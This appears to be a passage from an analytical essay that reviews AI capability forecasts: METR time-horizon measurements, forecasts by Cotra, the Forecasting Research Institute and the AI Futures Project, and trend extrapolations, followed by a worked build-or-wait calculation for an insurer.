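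The freelance projects are closer to real work. On the scale of a capability index, the odds of success on them rose by about 12% between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and more than fourfold between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. The apparent acceleration is uncertain because the first increase reflects a difference of one project, and the test conditions improved before the second. Between March and October, OpenAI's agents doubled their unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks. That is rapid progress, but two dates are too few to show whether the pace increased.

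## Forecasts and how they have fared

People who have to plan need dates, even ones extrapolated from only two data points, and forecasters have published many. Some forecasts were for 2025 and 2026, so we can compare them with what happened.

### Forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast how long a software task the best model would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, could do this with tasks of about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave slightly under 20 hours. Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, because progress might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance to less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance to more than about 40.

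Seven weeks later, Cotra thought this forecast was much too cautious. METR had just estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Opus 4.6, which had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. With ten months to go, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks. Her new guess for December was a time horizon of over 100 hours, if it could be measured.

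In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours, so Cotra's original forecast has done better so far than her revised one. METR had switched to harder tasks by then, so the comparison is imperfect, but at the current pace horizons won't reach the 100 hours in her revised forecast for almost seven months. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra knew this and said she didn't take the estimate literally, but she still changed her forecast a lot after one noisy result.

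Other METR staff made forecasts in an informal poll when the longest horizon METR had published was 2 hours 42 minutes. The dozen or so who answered gave an average chance of 68% that the figure would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would pass 32 hours. Doubling every seven months would have brought it to about ten hours by then. The figure is now 27 hours, which puts both forecasts on the right side of 50%, but two questions about one number are weak evidence of anyone's general forecasting ability. The staff also thought there was a good chance that METR wouldn't be able to report a comparable figure, and the change of tasks partly confirms this.

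A larger panel was too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

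The panel's longer forecast looks worse. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Getting there from 1.5 hours takes 2.4 doublings, so the forecast implies one doubling every 18 to 23 months, compared with a long-run average of one every seven months. The superforecasters' date of 2028 is easier to defend.

### Too fast for 2025, too slow for 2026

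*AI 2027*, the scenario of very rapid progress that Naam compared with company records, came out in April 2025. Its early benchmark targets proved too high. Commenters in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that summer that the best score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, was 75%, while the scenario had predicted 85% by then. The best score had been about 64% when the scenario came out, so models had made roughly half the predicted gain. One of the scenario's curves also projected an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes in August 2025, and the Mythos preview's was still under four hours in May 2026.

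In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this to 75%. An event the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would come in May 2028 at the lower pace and December 2027 at the higher one. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule, although those are easier to grade generously.

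Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also lowered his expectations in 2025. He had thought much larger training runs might bring an eight-hour horizon by that August, but GPT-5 reached just over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years.

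Whether that was too slow depends on which of METR's figures for GPT-5 we start from. The original figure, 2 hours 18 minutes, would have grown to about 15 hours by 20 November 2026, well short of 27. METR revised the figure to 3 hours 34 minutes after changing its tasks, and that would have grown to about 24 hours by the same date, which is very close.

In 2026, by contrast, most of the surprises were that AI progressed faster than forecast. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough at programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The team still underestimated how much AI was helping with research. Less than three months before METR's report on Anthropic, even the most aggressive version of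 their model put the chance that AI would be speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 in November at under 4%. They now think METR's findings imply that factor.

The same team expected too much of benchmarks in 2025 and too little of research in 2026. This record suggests widening the ranges of forecasts rather than correcting every forecast in one direction.

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, as Redwood Research recounts. Such AI would match or exceed the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. General models have since solved open problems in mathematics, but the public ones don't yet match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. None of the six models that Hong tested in November met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

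### The dates on offer now

Current forecasts run from next year to the middle of the century, and they concern different events.

The earliest date in the AI Futures Project's forecasts is for a *superhuman AI researcher*, which a company would choose to rely on alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think this will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put a 35–65% chance on AI being able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

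The forecasters used several methods, which gave dates more than a year apart. Extending the recent growth in models' judgement about research gives July or September 2027. Extending what Anthropic's staff report about their own productivity gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from running the full forecasting model many times and keeping only the runs in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. All these methods rely heavily on one company's recent progress, so they are less independent than several separate methods would be.

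Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who had argued that models' inability to learn on the job would hold them back, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

METR gives a longer-range forecast in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026). It uses deliberately conservative assumptions, and its median date for AI doing more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032.

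The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered the most demanding question about jobs. It was about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, and the year they expected this if it happened.

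| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| METR's simpler model, February 2026 | Over 99% of AI research automated | Late 2032 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | AI ahead of top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
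| Experts, April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The last two rows are conditional on the event happening this century, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If it does happen this century, the expert put a 50% chance on 2050 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is in roughly 2057.

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions?

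Forecasts of 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher and 2050 for AI that can do every office job might both be right, because the first could exist years before the second. But different definitions don't explain the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecast for all white-collar work and the panel's. The AI Futures Project gives 35–65% before 2028, while the median expert's answers imply about 20% by 2039, even though the AI Futures Project's standard is in most respects higher. It requires AI to beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, whereas the panel's system need only beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of them.

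Other conditions explain some of the difference. The system the panel was forecasting must be on sale and reasonably cheap, most panellists must agree that it exists, and governments may slow development. The panel also answered half a year before METR's report on Anthropic. I expect these factors to explain several years of the difference, but not two decades.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about what happens after AI takes over AI research. The AI Futures Project expects automated researchers to produce AI that can do everything else soon afterwards. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's findings cover only AI research, not this next step. Progress in other fields may have to wait until somebody collects the data each one needs. For example, even a model that excels at designing training methods can't determine in September whether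 the shop manager's Christmas stock will sell.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers as much as they report. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the best models. Tadepalli calculates that this means each person works only about 1.3 times as fast with them, because speeding everyone up is worth more than adding staff in the same proportion, since extra people get in one another's way. The figures imply that a team whose members work *x* times as fast is worth roughly *x*<sup>2</sup> times as many people. At 1.3 times the speed, a team could lose about 40% of its staff and still get as much done. At seven times, the figure Tadepalli had earlier used to explain Anthropic's acceleration, it could lose 98%, and few researchers would give up that many colleagues to keep the models.

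Tadepalli argues that the other part of the explanation may be that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. Doubling the usual growth in that computing power would multiply the pace of progress by about 1.24 with no additional help from AI. This seems a good reason to take METR's 80% attribution to AI less literally, though METR has seen confidential evidence that Tadepalli hasn't.

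None of these forecasts is for when employers will hand over roles. That would come later, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give about reorganising work.

### From 27 hours to a month

The simplest way to get a date is to extend a trend. A year of work is about 2,000 hours, so a month is 167. The number of doublings from 27 hours is

$$\log_2\frac{167}{27} \approx 2.6$$

which takes about nine and a half months at 3.6 months each. The 50% horizon would reach a month of work in early September 2027. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the rest alone.

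| Assumption changed | Date of a one-month horizon |
|---|---|
| None | September 2027 |
| The horizon doubles every seven months | June 2028 |
| The true horizon is now 62 hours | April 2027 |
| The true horizon is now 12 hours | January 2028 |
| The success rate must be 80% | April to June 2028 |
| The success rate must be 99%, with a constant failure rate | July 2029 |

The third and fourth rows allow for the error in METR's human times that ErnestScribbler considered, which moves the date by more than four months in either direction. The likely error in the doubling time moves it by less than a month. Over a short forecast, uncertainty about models' current abilities can therefore matter more than uncertainty in the measured rate of improvement.

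The 99% row is the least reliable. Using Ord's curve with a falling failure rate moves the date to September 2030. The whole calculation also assumes that going from 27 hours to 167 is as hard as earlier increases by the same factor, but Nguyen and Fithian found that this isn't always true.

Extrapolating from OpenAI's workplace records gives a much later date. They implied a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026, doubling every five months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a month of work in mid-2029, after more than six doublings. Naam would presumably consider even that date optimistic, since horizons at higher success rates grew more slowly.

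### From near-total failure to 90%

The share of freelance projects that AI completes acceptably can't keep doubling, because it stops at 100%. A logistic line allows for this. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds,

$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

rises by the same amount each month. The automation rate went from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months, which took *L* from −3.66 to −1.67, or 0.25 a month. At that rate it reaches 50% about seven months after mid-2026 and 90% about 16 months after. There is no newer score to add, so the table varies the assumptions.

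| Assumption changed | 50% of projects | 90% of projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | January 2027 | October 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5's true rate was 21% | November 2026 | July 2027 |
| Its true rate was 12% | April 2027 | March 2028 |
| Half the rise in *L* came from the better test set-up | August 2027 | February 2029 |
| The rate can never pass 80% | February 2027 | Never |
| The rate rises by a fixed number of points a month | March 2028 | March 2030 |

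In the fifth row, the most instructive, a fifth of the projects need something that progress along present lines will never supply, such as an eye for whether a ring looks careless. The curve would still pass through the same two scores and reach 50% only a month later, so we would have almost no warning before it levelled off. The fourth row also deserves some weight, because the test conditions improved so much during those eight months.

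The unaided success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. By the same method, it would reach 90% about 16 months later, in February 2028. If researchers were delegating easier tasks by October, and the March rate on comparable tasks was really 30%, the date moves to October 2028. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, the agents will never reach 90%.

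The longer tasks provide a check on this extrapolation. Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, a faster rise in *L* than for the short tasks. If both lines stayed straight, success on the longer tasks would reach 90% slightly sooner, and from about December 2027 agents would succeed more often on the longer tasks than on the short ones. That could happen if the long tasks researchers chose suited agents unusually well, but it is more likely that at least one line stops being straight before then.

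### Should the insurer build or wait?

For the insurer that wants to check repair invoices, the exact date often matters less than how quickly a narrow tool pays for itself. Suppose the tool costs *C*, takes *b* months to build and then saves *v* a month until month *T*, when a general model can do the job without it. The insurer's net gain from building is

$$v(T-b) - C$$

so building pays whenever *T* is later than *b* + *C*/*v*. Take a tool that needs six months to build and saves $50,000 a month. If it costs $300,000, the general model has to stay away for at least 12 months. If it costs $1.2 million, the general model has to stay away for 30.

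Nobody has a trend for invoice checking, but we can use the dates for 90% of freelance projects as a substitute. Those dates are October 2027, February 2029 and March 2030, or about 10, 26 and 39 months after December 2026.

| General model takes over after | Gain from the $300,000 tool | Gain from the $1.2 million tool |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | −$100,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| 26 months | $700,000 | −$200,000 |
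| 39 months | $1,350,000 | $450,000 |

The insurer should build the cheap tool even if it strongly suspects the tool won't be needed for long. With an 85% chance of the first date and a 15% chance of the second, the expected gain is still $20,000, because the insurer can lose only a little in the first case. The expensive tool makes sense only for an insurer that is fairly confident progress will be slow. These sums leave out upkeep, which would favour waiting, and the value of the collected invoices and tests, which would favour building because they would still be useful after the tool is retired.

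Better models also make the tool quicker to build, which might seem a reason to delay. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

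Suppose a model that much better comes out four months after the insurer could start its six-month build, and any work left to do then speeds up as much as METR's task did. Starting at once and switching to the new model when it arrives would take 5.1 months in total, compared with 7.3 months if the insurer waited for the model before starting. Even a jump of that size is no reason to put off the build.

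An employer filling a whole role can't do this calculation, because nobody has a trend from which to estimate *T* for a job like the finance manager's at Georgetown. Leaving the post empty would also harm the employer every month, beginning when the first set of accounts went unfiled.
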